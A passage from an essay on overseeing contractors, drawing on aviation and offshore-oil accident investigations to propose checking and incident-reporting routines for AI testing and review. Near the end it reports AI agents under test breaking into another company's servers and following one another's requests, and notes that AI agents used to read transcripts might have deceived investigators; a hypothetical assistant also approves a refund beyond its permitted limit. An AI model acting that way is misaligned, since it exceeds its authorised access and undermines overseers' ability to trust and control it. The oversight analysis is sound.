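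The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) describes how boxes of oxygen generators came to be aboard ValuJet Flight 592. ValuJet had grown from two aircraft to 52 in less than three years and had no facilities for heavy maintenance. It sent three second-hand aircraft to SabreTech, a repair station in Miami, where the ageing generators on two of them had to be replaced. Mechanics removed about 144 generators, and about 138 of them had never been fired and were still live.

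One step on ValuJet's work card, the list of instructions for the job, was to put a safety cap on any generator that had not been fired. SabreTech's Miami workshop had never done this job and had no caps. Its contract appeared to make ValuJet responsible for supplying them, but neither company ordered any. One mechanic said he had raised the problem with a supervisor, who denied hearing about it. The mechanics were working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day it was late.

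The mechanics signed the cards anyway. An inspector who knew about the missing caps also signed, after a colleague assured him that the stores department would deal with them. The generators went into cardboard boxes, and a mechanic carried three of the five boxes to the shipping area without telling anyone there what they contained.

A few days later a prospective customer was due to inspect the workshop, so a manager told staff to clear the floor of the shipping area. A stock clerk who did not know what the cylinders were assumed from their green tags that they were empty. He repacked them and had a colleague describe them as empty on the shipping ticket. ValuJet's staff then loaded them onto a passenger flight, although the airline was not authorised to carry hazardous materials.

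Nobody told the clerk that the generators were live or how to make them safe, though several people knew at least part of this. Some of the mechanics had set generators off themselves and knew how hot they became. The manufacturer's manual explained how to fire old generators before throwing them away, but ValuJet's work card left out the step on storage and disposal. Alaska Airlines' card for the same job included instructions for firing them and labelling them as hazardous waste.

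ValuJet's checks also failed. It had audited SabreTech that February and found, among other things, that the station did not display its certificate where the public could see it and had not labelled some spray bottles properly. ValuJet asked for a written reply within 30 days and never received one. ValuJet also had three representatives at the workshop, two of them contractors. One of the three told investigators that he had seen generators without caps, warned the mechanics that they were dangerous and spent more than three weeks getting a box of them moved. He did not find out where the box went. SabreTech's staff denied that he had spoken to them about caps.

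Agencies supplied 442 of the 587 people who worked on the three aircraft, or 75%. The generator job alone involved 72 people, and SabreTech had no consistent way of telling each shift what the previous one had done. But the NTSB was unsure whether the poor handovers had contributed to the accident, and permanent employees could have made every mistake in this chain. The NTSB blamed SabreTech's handling of the generators, ValuJet's poor oversight and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in that type of cargo hold.

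### Air Midwest 5481

At SabreTech the necessary knowledge was in the building. In the second accident, probably nobody on the shift had it.

Air Midwest, a small airline, hired Raytheon Aerospace to provide the site manager, inspectors and mechanics for its maintenance station in Huntington, West Virginia. Raytheon Aerospace hired the mechanics from another company, SMART. The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) describes how, on the night of January 6, 2003, a Raytheon Aerospace inspector was training two SMART mechanics on the job at the station. One of them had to check the tension of the cables that move the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft's nose up or down.

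The mechanic found the tension too low. The manual had no separate procedure for adjusting it, only a long one for setting up the whole elevator system. He and the inspector discussed which steps to leave out, and he adjusted the tension. The inspector then stamped the work as inspected. The maintenance record cited the full procedure and described the elevator as working normally.

The elevator could now move down only about 7 degrees instead of 14 or 15. The aircraft made nine flights without trouble, and one pilot called it "a good flying airplane". Before the tenth, on January 8, the crew moved the controls through their full range and took off. This time the aircraft was carrying 19 passengers and heavy luggage, and its weight was too far back. Its nose rose to 54 degrees, and the pilots could not push it down in time. All 21 people on board died. The NTSB attributed the crash to both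 the faulty adjustment and the loading.

The shift did not understand why the skipped steps mattered. The steps were in the manual, but a person who didn't know their purpose could easily see them as a waste of time. SMART left training to the companies that hired its mechanics, according to AIN's *Misrigged elevator and tail heavy condition spelled doom* (2008), an article in the aviation trade press. Five of the mechanics working that night reportedly had "virtually no Beech 1900 experience". The NTSB found that mechanics working on another Beech 1900 that August had also skipped a step in the manual, so the problem was not limited to Huntington.

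The inspection did not catch the error. FAA rules forbid people to inspect their own work. The inspector had not made the adjustment, but he had helped decide how to do it, so he was checking his own judgment. A simple test of the result might have caught the error even if nobody understood its cause. FlightGlobal's *Safety board demands post-service checks following probe into 1900D that crashed* reported that mechanics had not previously been required to do such a test after working on flight controls. The NTSB recommended a complete functional check after maintenance on any critical flight system.

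### What the two audits found

The DOT Office of Inspector General visited 15 repair stations and nine airlines, and repeatedly found that one checker had relied on another's work. FAA inspectors could approve a station by reading the airline's audit of it, without visiting it. They did so even for an airline whose audit programme the FAA itself had criticised. The FAA inspectors for one airline visited only four of its 15 major maintenance suppliers in three years. They took five years to visit an engine workshop that had handled 39 of the 53 engines repaired for the airline.

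One repair station repaired 24 landing gears wrongly over two years. The FAA, the airline's auditors and the station's own auditors all missed the error until the airline had trouble with its landing gear. At another station, two airline audits and two FAA inspections missed serious weaknesses. A different airline, which was considering hiring the station, then found problems so serious that the station stopped work for more than a month. Perhaps that airline looked harder because it had not yet hired the station.

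Airlines had traditionally written their manuals for their own staff, and the procedures did not always work for contractors. In one case, mechanics at a repair station had completed the airline's training but had not fully understood its landing gear requirements. An aircraft they had worked on had to turn back after take-off because its nose wheel would not retract. The airline then retrained them using photographs of how each part fitted together.

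Eight years later the GAO found that inspections were no longer scarce at every station. Some stations received about 50 visits a year from the FAA offices that oversee airlines, in addition to visits from the offices that oversee repair stations. But the FAA's new system for directing inspectors to the riskiest stations did not consider how much work each station did. The GAO recommended adding this, but the FAA disagreed, saying it already considered related information. The FAA accepted a second recommendation, to work out how to tell whether the system was effective.

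Neither audit compared contracted maintenance with work that airlines did themselves. The inspector general also chose stations that airlines used heavily, and many of the faults it found were not immediate dangers. Its findings are strong evidence that the checks were weak, but they don't show whether a host would be safer without contractors.

### Does contracting make flying less safe?

Two studies suggest that contracting has not made flying noticeably more dangerous. *Airline Maintenance Outsource Strategy and Aviation Safety*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, used data on major US passenger airlines from 1995 to 2019 to examine whether the amount of maintenance an airline contracted out affected its rates of accidents and less serious incidents. After accounting for each airline's profits and the state of the economy, it found no effect. Interviews with mechanics, managers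 and regulators supported this conclusion, although interviewees also described a shortage of money and staff for oversight. More profitable airlines tended to have better safety records.

The other study, *A Preliminary Investigation of Maintenance Contributions to Commercial Air Transport Accidents* (Khan, Ayiei and colleagues, 2020), examined 1,277 accidents on scheduled flights worldwide from 2008 to 2019. Maintenance contributed to 35 of them, or 2.8%. The frequency of maintenance-related accidents fell by about 5% a year, compared with 2% for all accidents.

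As at nuclear plants, accidents are so rare that either study could miss a real effect. Suppose an airline has four accidents a year and maintenance contributes to 2.8% of them. If contracting doubled the number of maintenance accidents, the airline's average would rise from 4 to about 4.1. Chance alone could easily change the yearly total by two, so nobody looking at the overall accident rate would notice. The dissertation's use of incidents helps because they are more common, but many of them also have nothing to do with maintenance.

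Aircraft, engines and warning systems also improved over these years. If contracting made maintenance slightly worse and so caused a few accidents, but better aircraft prevented more, the total would still fall. This is a particular problem for the study of trends, because it did not record who had done the maintenance. The study also began in 2008, after the rapid growth in contracting by US airlines. In the years for which the GAO has figures, the share of maintenance they contracted out hardly changed, so a fall in accidents in those years can't show what happens when the share rises.

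Airlines also choose what to contract out, which could bias the results in either direction. An airline may contract out the jobs it finds easy to check and keep the ones that worry it, which would make contracting look safer than it is. An airline short of money may contract out more work and also cut back on safety in other ways, which would make contracting look less safe than it is. Controlling for profits removes only part of this bias.

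I would not conclude from any of this that contracting is harmless, but a large general effect on airline safety now seems unlikely.

The dissertation concludes that contracting is good for safety "if it is done properly". The airline evidence comes from an industry with certified workshops, approved manuals and a regulator that inspects both airlines and contractors. AI testing and review have few such arrangements, so a host that wants the airlines' results has to do most of the checking itself.

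### A checking routine for AI testing and review

The insurer could adapt four of the airlines' checks for its testers, its vendor's readers and the outside firm that attacks its chatbot. The suggested frequencies are untested.

| Step | What the insurer does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Know every subcontractor | Asks each supplier who did last month's work, who employs them and which AI tools they used, and compares the names with the accounts that logged in | Monthly |
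| Sample finished work | Has an employee repeat a random selection of tests and ratings without seeing the contractor's results | Weekly |
| Watch work in progress | Has an employee sit with the people doing the work for half a day and note every shortcut | Monthly |
| Have someone able to redo it | Has an employee do one whole task alone on the current model | Before each major update |

A list of subcontractors is of little use if it contains only the companies the host pays. Air Midwest contracted with Raytheon Aerospace, but the mechanic who adjusted the cables came from SMART. A list can also draw attention to the wrong suppliers. The FAA asked airlines to name their ten biggest maintenance suppliers, but the airlines ranked them by number of requests, so a workshop that received 30 emergency slides in one shipment ranked below one that received four in separate shipments. The insurer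 might list the outside firm, which sends large invoices, and overlook a freelancer who writes half the test questions.

AI may be doing some of the work. OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do their rating. If the vendor's readers paste conversations into a chatbot, the insurer has an unlisted subcontractor. If that chatbot runs on the same model as the insurer's own, it may approve the mistakes the readers are meant to catch.

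Sampling finished work fails when the host checks only the paperwork. At Huntington, the record of the faulty work had the right stamps and cited the right procedure, and SabreTech's cards had all their signatures even though the work was not done properly. An employee who reruns a sample of AI tests avoids this problem, but the employee should choose the sample, since a vendor might pick its best work. The number of cases to rerun depends on how rare the errors are. Rerunning tests also won't reveal that a test is missing.

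The host also has to check that the problems it finds have been fixed. In 2002 an FAA inspector found that a foreign repair station was not controlling the temperature and humidity in the room where it inspected engine bearings. In March 2006 an inspector accepted the staff's word that the room met the requirements and did not look inside. That August he found the same problem. If the vendor says it has retrained its readers to recognise questions about flood cover, the insurer should test them on new examples before closing the matter.

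Watching the work is the best way to catch a shortcut that doesn't show in the records, as at Huntington. It fails when the observer has too many other duties or too little authority. ValuJet's representatives also had to keep the work on schedule, and the contract barred them from supervising SabreTech's staff. At one station in the 2008 audit, one airline's representatives said they spent 35% of their time on the workshop floor, while another airline's spent about 70%. Some representatives kept no record of what they saw, so nobody could look for patterns.

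An announced visit can also change what people do. SabreTech's staff cleared the boxes from the floor because a customer had planned an inspection. If Marta spends a morning with the vendor's team leader, she should ask about last week's conversations as well as the ones on the screen. She might learn that the leader no longer passes on any type of conversation that Marta once sent back as harmless. She should be able to have that rule changed and to check later that the team has stopped following it.

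Having someone who can redo the work is part of being an intelligent customer. The check can fail if the person redoing the work also taught the contractor, because both may take the same shortcut, as the inspector and his trainee did. At the insurer, the employee who leads the testing has presumably taught the three agency workers, so someone else, perhaps an incident investigator, should sometimes repeat a whole task. The check can also fail if the person redoing the work is out of practice.

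A functional check needs less skill. Suppose the agency engineer loosens the flood filter because it is holding back too many harmless answers. The ticket is marked complete, and the chatbot handles ordinary questions normally for nine days. Someone who knows nothing about filters could send the chatbot twenty awkward questions about flood damage, including one inside a long email chain, and see whether the filter still holds back every answer. The insurer should do this after every change to a filter, without waiting for the weekly or monthly checks.

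The routine takes time that a contractor's price does not include. Checking the three agency testers alone would take about three days a month: half a day of sampling each week, plus half a day of watching and half a day of checking names each month. The testing lead has roughly eight days a month for such checks, so this is feasible, but it leaves less time for the vendor's fourteen readers, whose work Marta or one of her colleagues would have to check. The insurer should count those days when it compares the cost of contractors with that of hiring. It should also check its employees' work the same way, since a permanent employee can skip a step or sign for a missing cap just as easily.

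## Passing on incident history: evidence from offshore oil

An employee who checks a contractor's work can see what went wrong this week, but may not know that the same thing went wrong elsewhere four months ago, because the people who saw it work for another company or in another country. This happened to the crew of an oil rig in 2010, and investigators later traced how far the warning had spread.

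### Who does the work on a rig

To drill offshore, an oil company leases a block of seabed, designs the well and becomes its operator, the company in charge. Other companies do most of the physical work. BP was the operator of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean supplied the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and its crew. Halliburton pumped the cement, and one of its subsidiaries monitored data from the well. Other firms managed the drilling fluid and supplied fittings. Two BP supervisors, called well site leaders, were always aboard to direct the work.

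President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate the accident. Its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) states that 126 people were aboard the rig that day, of whom only "a handful" worked for BP.

Contractors carry out at least 80% of the work offshore, according to the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), from a study of risk in the Gulf. Claims Journal gave the figure as 80% of workers, which is not quite the same measure. US regulators can require a safety management system only from operators, while regulators around the North Sea can also require one from contractors. In US waters it is therefore mostly up to the operator to make sure that what one company knows reaches the others.

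### The pressure test at Macondo

On April 20, 2010, the crew was closing up the well so that a smaller rig could finish it later. Until then a heavy liquid called drilling mud had held down the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, which would leave the cement at the bottom of the well as the only physical barrier.

The crew first had to check whether the cement was holding, using a negative pressure test. In this test, drillers lower the pressure inside the well to what it will be without the mud, bleed off what remains and watch. The cement has sealed the well if the pressure stays at zero, but a rise means something is leaking in.

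According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, the crew could not get the pressure below 266 pounds per square inch on the first attempt, and it jumped to 1,262 when they closed the pipe. They tightened a leaking seal and tried again. The pressure fell to zero but then rose to at least 773. On the third attempt it rose from zero to 1,400.

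Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, reportedly explained the 1,400 psi reading as a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud above a rubber seal pressed on the liquid below it. Anderson died that night, so the account comes from the BP staff who were with him. Don Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, then insisted on a second test using another pipe that led to the same place. The pressure in that pipe stayed at zero for 30 minutes while the first pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The two readings should have matched, and nobody explained why they didn't. At 8pm the group declared the test a success. The first explosion came at 9:49pm, and 11 men died.

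Neither BP nor Transocean had trained its people to run or interpret this test, and no regulation or industry standard explained how. The BP leaders seem to have trusted Anderson's experience. Transocean has since argued that its driller and supervisor were "tradesmen" not competent to interpret the result. Both companies had people present, and each could later say the other should have understood the result.

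Two senior BP engineers, Pat O'Bryan and David Sims, were visiting the rig during the test and probably would have understood the readings, but the well site leaders didn't ask them. Days later one of the leaders emailed the bladder explanation to colleagues, and O'Bryan replied with several lines of question marks. Sims and three other BP managers and engineers told the Commission's lawyers that the bladder effect does not exist and that they would have insisted on more tests. They had an interest in saying so, but every witness agreed with them about the physics. No BP rule required the leaders to call anyone.

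The people on the rig also lacked information that might have made them more suspicious. BP's engineers ashore knew this cement job was riskier than usual, because they had used less cement than normal, pumped it slowly and fitted fewer pipe-centring devices than Halliburton's computer model called for. They did not stress this to the people running the test. Halliburton had laboratory results suggesting that the cement mixture was unstable, and apparently never reported some of them to BP. Halliburton's engineer also didn't suggest a further check on the cement, partly because he "was never asked". A technician from another contractor described the usual attitude as "Third party, we do what the company man requests."

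A host company that hires an expert firm may assume the firm will report anything worrying. At Macondo, BP was counting on Halliburton to raise concerns, but Halliburton was waiting for BP to ask.

### How long BP's people had been in their jobs

John Konrad, who wrote a book about the disaster, has said that nobody in BP's engineering team had been in the job for more than six months, and gCaptain, the shipping news site he edits, has repeated the claim. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported more narrowly, from the official hearings, that five senior BP officials who supervised the drilling had less than six months' experience in their roles. Robert Kaluza, one of the two well site leaders, had been in his role for four days, and Sims had been in his for 18 days.

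The narrower claim is better supported, but it can still mislead. Sims had led the well's engineering team until a reorganisation that spring, so he was new to his post but not to the well. Drilling at Macondo began only in October 2009, so nobody could have worked on it for much more than six months.

Kaluza's assignment is the clearest case of lost knowledge. He was standing in for a well site leader who knew the rig and had gone ashore for compulsory training. BP's rules required several managers to approve the loss of anyone with specific knowledge of a project, but BP didn't follow them. A federal investigation also criticised BP for failing to document and communicate personnel changes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011).

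Kaluza and Sims were BP employees. Anderson, who worked for the contractor Transocean, had joined the Deepwater Horizon when it was new. On retention alone, Transocean had done better than BP, yet Anderson's long service seems to have made a wrong explanation more convincing. Years on a system help people with the problems that came up in those years, but they help less with a result that nobody has learned to interpret. People listening to an experienced colleague may not notice the difference.

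### The near-miss in the North Sea

Four months before the Macondo blowout, another Transocean rig had almost the same accident. Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* identifies it as the Sedco 711, which was working on a Shell oilfield in the North Sea. On December 23, 2009, its crew ran a negative pressure test on the only barrier in the well and declared the test a success. The barrier then failed while they were replacing mud with seawater. Gas entered the pipe leading up to the rig, and mud spewed onto the floor. The crew closed the well, but the incident caused 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million.

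Transocean did investigate, and it drew good lessons. In a presentation for a conference call in March, it warned that "tested barriers can fail" and that the successful test had made the crew less alert. Only North Sea supervisors took part in the call.

On April 5 Transocean posted an advisory on an online system that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could open, but didn't tell them about it. The advisory listed five things that a crew must work out before replacing mud with a lighter liquid, including the point at which the liquid in the well would no longer be heavy enough to hold back the oil and gas. On April 14, six days before the blowout, Transocean sent out a fuller advisory, but only to North Sea staff. Its title referred to a loss of control during "upper completion", a later stage of work than drilling. Transocean's operations manager for the Gulf admitted that drilling crews might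 not read an advisory with that title.

There is no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw either advisory. Transocean said the advisories only restated good practice the crew already knew, and that the North Sea incident involved a different stage of work and a different barrier. The National Commission called those differences "largely cosmetic", and its lawyers found no evidence that the crew had taken any of the five steps.

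The Commission concluded that events "may have unfolded very differently" if the crew had known, and it is hard to make a stronger claim. A crew that trusted the bladder explanation might have decided that the advisory didn't apply to them. Still, the advisory described people who had trusted a successful test and were wrong, which was the mistake the Deepwater Horizon's crew later made.

Transocean didn't give the information to BP either, though BP could have used it. A contractor that works for several clients will often know about incidents at one client that another would benefit from knowing about. A vendor that reviews chatbots for four companies is in this position, and confidentiality clauses may stop it from telling one company about incidents at another.

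### Piper Alpha

Safety knowledge can also be lost between two shifts on the same platform. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killed 167 people. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, described the day at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018).

An engineer on the day shift had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. He could not finish by 6pm, so he filled in a permit stating that the pump must stay off. The permit never reached the right tray. Shortly before 10pm the night shift, trying to keep the platform's power on, started the pump. Gas escaped from the cover and exploded.

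Rae had arrived by helicopter that day with 16 others and went to bed before his night shift without any safety induction. He said the public inquiry had found that several of the production staff had been temporarily promoted and were not fully familiar with their duties. The industry accepted all 106 of the inquiry's recommendations.

Rae gave his account thirty years later and was not in the control room, but the missing permit is a plain example of a good record kept in the wrong place. The same thing could happen at the insurer if an engineer switches off the flood filter for repairs at 5pm and leaves a note where the evening shift doesn't look, so that nobody on the shift knows the filter is off.

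### How far contracting was to blame

Many of the failures at Macondo occurred within individual companies. Transocean didn't pass a lesson it had learned in one sea to its crew in another. BP's engineers ashore didn't warn BP's leaders on the rig, and BP's cement expert never saw the laboratory data. A rig staffed entirely by employees could have had all of these problems. gCaptain's *How AUVs Are Used To Spot Oil Plumes After A Spill* raises another possible gap. A different Transocean rig had started the Macondo well, and it was unclear whether its crew had briefed the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

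Other failures did occur at the boundaries between companies. Halliburton kept test results from BP, and contractors with doubts deferred to the client. The Commission's lawyers wrote that nobody could drill safely without specialist firms, but they faulted BP for supervising its contractors badly.

There is no comparison group that could settle how much each kind of failure mattered. Investigators study the well that blew out, not the wells where communication was just as bad but nothing happened. Contractors also do most of the work on almost every rig, so there are few employee-run rigs to compare with.

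Accident statistics don't fill the gap. Tamim, Scott and colleagues report in *Roles of Contractors in Process Safety* that contractors' share of all deaths at work in the United States rose from 12% in 2011 to 17% in 2014, and that their share in petroleum refineries was 67% over those years. These shares don't show whether contractors died at a higher rate than employees unless we also know how much of the work contractors did. If they worked 80% of the hours in refineries, a 67% share would make their death rate about half that of employees. If they worked 40%, their rate would be about three times that of employees.

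A death also doesn't show who made the mistake. In 2005, an explosion at a refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, all of them contractors. One cause of the deaths was the poor placement of portable trailers.

The same paper lists the root causes of nine major accidents. In five, they include a failure to learn from an earlier incident or to act on what it had revealed. The nine accidents aren't a random sample, so this proportion may not be typical, but the problem was clearly not limited to Macondo.

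### Why a low injury rate is poor reassurance

On the day of the blowout, people on the Deepwater Horizon were celebrating a record low number of injuries. Donald Holmstrom, a former director at the US Chemical Safety Board, described this at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018).

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) separates personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and other injuries, which companies do through training, protective equipment and watching how people behave. Process safety means keeping dangerous material under control, which depends on design, maintenance and barriers that work. A crew can follow every personal safety rule while the cement at the bottom of the well is leaking. Two of the figures Transocean tracked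 most closely were injury rates and the number of cards on which workers noted how colleagues did their jobs, and neither would have revealed a misread pressure test.

Managers like to track injuries because they are common enough to count every month. The National Academies' 2023 study found that recent changes in the industry's main safety indicators still appeared to come from injuries, and that the data were not yet good enough to estimate the risk of a major accident.

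The insurer's closest equivalent to an injury rate is the share of ordinary replies that are wrong or rude, which could fall every month while the filter on flood answers was failing. To judge the risk of a serious incident, a board should ask how many filters failed a check, how often people overrode an alert and how many fixes from earlier incidents are overdue. These figures are small and harder to interpret, and a rise may only mean that people are reporting more.

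### Getting a contractor to report a near-miss

The rest of this section follows a hypothetical near-miss from the person who saw it to the people who needed to know. The company responsible developed the AI model behind the insurer's chatbot and also supplies many other businesses.

Ines works for a vendor that tests the developer's models. She is testing an assistant that a travel company plans to use for refunds. The company's first message to the assistant includes a rule that a manager must approve any refund over £500. After 62 messages, the assistant approves a £2,300 refund without asking anyone. Ines tries again and it follows the rule. She wonders whether she made a mistake.

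She has reasons to say nothing. Her vendor counts the reports that turn out to be wrong, and its contract comes up for renewal in six weeks. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had similar worries. In a review shortly before the blowout, only 46.3% of participants thought they could report, without fear of reprisal, an action of their own that had led to a risky situation. One described seeing colleagues lose their jobs over a bad observation card. Someone else on a drill floor may see a mistake that goes unreported, which is less likely when a reviewer works alone. The 46.3% figure measures whether people felt safe reporting, not whether they reported, but if a similar share of lone reviewers report their mistakes, a developer could be missing about half of those mistakes.

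Holmstrom recommended anonymous reporting and real protection for workers. Nobody seems to have tested how well such arrangements work in AI oversight, but the developer could reasonably start with these:

- Ines reports directly to the developer's incident team, without going through her manager at the vendor.
- The form accepts "this looked odd and I couldn't repeat it", and the developer pays for the time it takes to fill in.
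- The developer leaves near-miss reports out of the vendor's performance scores and its decision on renewal.
- If the vendor drops someone who has recently made a report, the developer asks why.

The promise has to be in the contract, or the vendor may reasonably doubt it. It should not protect someone who causes harm on purpose or hides it.

Engineers will want to ask Ines what she typed, which is difficult if her report is anonymous. Someone outside both teams could know her name and pass on their questions. In a team of eight testers her manager may guess anyway, so protecting her matters more than keeping her name secret. The developer should also be wary of a vendor that reports nothing, since its testers may have learned not to mention problems.

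### What the record has to contain

The developer's engineers find the cause in two days. When a conversation gets long, the software replaces the older messages with a summary to save space. Sometimes the summary leaves out the rule about managers. The engineers write up the problem for someone who joins next year and has never heard of the travel company.

| What a newcomer needs | Entry |
|---|---|
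| A title that describes the cause | Rules given early in a conversation can vanish when the software summarises it |
| What happened | In a test, a refund assistant approved £2,300 without asking a manager, after 62 messages |
| Why nobody expected it | The assistant had passed all 40 standard tests, the longest of which had 12 messages |
| The cause, and how sure the engineers are | The summary dropped the rule. This happened in 7 of 20 repeat runs, and they don't know why it doesn't happen every time |
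| Where else it could happen | Any assistant that receives its rules in the conversation, especially if users paste in long documents |
| What changed, and what must stay | The software now repeats the rules after every summary. This makes replies slightly slower, so someone may want to remove it |
| How to see it | The saved conversation, the model version and the settings |
| Whom to ask, and when to check again | Two named people, at least one an employee. Check again whenever the model or the summarising software changes |

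The title of an incident report affects who reads it. "Refund assistant skips approval" would be accurate, but people who don't work on refunds would ignore it, as drillers might ignore an advisory about well completion.

The third row also comes from the North Sea incident. The assistant had passed its tests, and people relaxed. Without this row, a newcomer may think that the earlier team was careless and that a careful team has nothing to worry about. The record should also keep Ines's own description, because a drier document is easier to skim. The Commission noticed that Transocean's April 14 advisory was less vivid than the presentation it came from.

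If the problem is as common on other systems as it was in the developer's runs (7 in 20), someone who tries the long conversation once on their own system has a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After seven tries, the chance of having missed the problem falls to about 5%.

### Who should read it, and how to tell that they understood

Transocean sent its fuller advisory to people who worked in the same sea as the incident. The developer should instead send its advisory to everyone who could encounter the same conditions. These are the engineers who work on the summarising software, whoever approves releases, testers who handle long conversations at every vendor, and business customers who put their rules in the first message.

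The developer shouldn't send every record to everyone. If it sent 20 records a week to 30 people, and each record took ten minutes to read, they would spend 100 hours a week reading between them, and most would soon stop. The developer can put the rest in a searchable archive, as long as nobody counts that as telling people, since access to an archive wasn't enough to inform the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

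Customers and vendors need a version without the travel company's name or any detail that would help an attacker. Lawyers may still object. Chris Beckett, who used to run Pacific Drilling, told the workshop that other companies were shocked when his company shared full details of its incidents. But companies that produce 92% of the oil and gas in US federal waters now voluntarily report safety data to a shared system, although the National Academies found the reporting incomplete.

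The insurer's testing lead receives the record and decides it doesn't apply, because the insurer's chatbot pays no refunds and its conversations average nine messages. Marta disagrees, because she knows customers paste in email chains, a few of them longer than Ines's whole test. The insurer's first message includes a rule that only a person may tell a customer a claim is covered. They run 20 conversations with long email chains, and in six of them the chatbot tells the customer the claim is covered. The developer could not have known about the email chains, and Marta would not have known to try this without the record. If the record had gone only to the insurer's purchasing department, the department probably would not have passed it on.

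A receipt shows only that a message arrived. After the blowout, investigators asked Paul Johnson, Transocean's manager for the rig, whether he had known on April 20 one of the technical points behind the advisory. He answered, "No. I'm thinking hard and clear about this, no." Transocean could have tested his knowledge by asking him about that point a week before the blowout.

The developer could do this with a case that looks different but has the same cause. It shows the eight testers on Ines's team a long conversation in which an assistant that books medical appointments stops asking for a patient's consent. Five suspect that the summary caused this. The other three remembered the record as being about money, so the developer adds the appointment case as a second example and tests them again with a new case. It should also ask customers what they changed, since understanding a record doesn't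 help the insurer if its rule still disappears.

No matter how long a team remembers a failure, people who join later need to read the records that still apply to their work before they start, and to work through a case themselves.

Somebody should also tell Ines what came of her report, including that it helped the insurer find a problem of its own. If she hears nothing, she may not bother to file another.

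## Hiring outsiders for independence or special skill

Ines had a reason to keep quiet because her vendor's contract was coming up for renewal. Employees have a similar reason when the person who made a bad decision also sets their pay. An external evaluator is less dependent on the host and leaves when the work is done. Leaving would be a weakness in a reviewer like Marta, but it may help someone whose job is to deliver bad news.

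### What outsiders can offer

Outsiders can often publish their concerns about the risks a company is taking, while employees can usually raise them only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives the example of a recent assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reported that the company was using AI to speed up its model development significantly, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

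Outsiders are also less likely to share the host's assumptions. OpenAI says it uses them partly to guard against self-confirmation. The insurer's testing lead dismissed the warning about long conversations because the insurer's own conversations averaged nine messages. A tester who had never heard that figure might have tried a long conversation.

An outsider may have seen several companies' systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they monitored AI. An employee of one of those developers could not have compared them in this way. The heart surgeons' experience at other hospitals did little for their patients at a given hospital, so a host shouldn't expect an outsider to know its system's quirks. But an outsider can tell the host that other companies catch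 a problem the host has stopped looking for.

Some skills are also needed too rarely to justify hiring an employee. Suppose the insurer has two major updates a year and wants an expert to spend three weeks attacking each one before release. That is six of about 46 working weeks, so an employee hired for it would spend 87% of their time on other work and get out of practice. Some tests need expensive materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that a realistic test of a model's hacking ability would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

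The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes outsiders who test a model using their own methods from those who add expertise or capacity. Only the first group needs to be independent. A host organization can put an expert hired for a skill under its own managers, but doing the same to someone hired for independence would undermine that independence.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

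In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the process in enough detail to show what a skilled team can and can't learn in a short visit.

The team consisted of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was on contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

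The outside team depended on OpenAI's staff throughout. It could not search the company's infrastructure itself or run the main model involved, so it had to ask for data. Nine OpenAI researchers explained how the datasets had come about and what they thought the agents had been doing. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. An outsider would have had trouble guessing that, and the agreed scope didn't allow the team to check it.

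On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196, some of which the team already had. METR revised its report substantially after each return visit.

One mistake the team corrected was reading "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the agents' messages, as a stage of a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. The mistake was small, but the researchers were capable and had been reading the messages for days, and it could easily have reached the public if the investigation had ended after the two days first planned.

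The team also had far more material than it could read. Reading all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days would have meant 72 a day for each of the three people, and most were extremely long. The team gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not have done the work in the time available without them. METR warned that the agents had made errors that it did not notice for some time, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

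OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the planned fixes would work. A newcomer to OpenAI's safety team would want to know all three, so METR's report could not replace the company's own incident record.

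METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could say when a removal mattered. METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these concerns had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Few organisations admit to such pressure, but readers can't tell how much difference it made.

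### Losing the inside contact

About five weeks after METR published its report, around the time Robinson quit, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They were Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the incident; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

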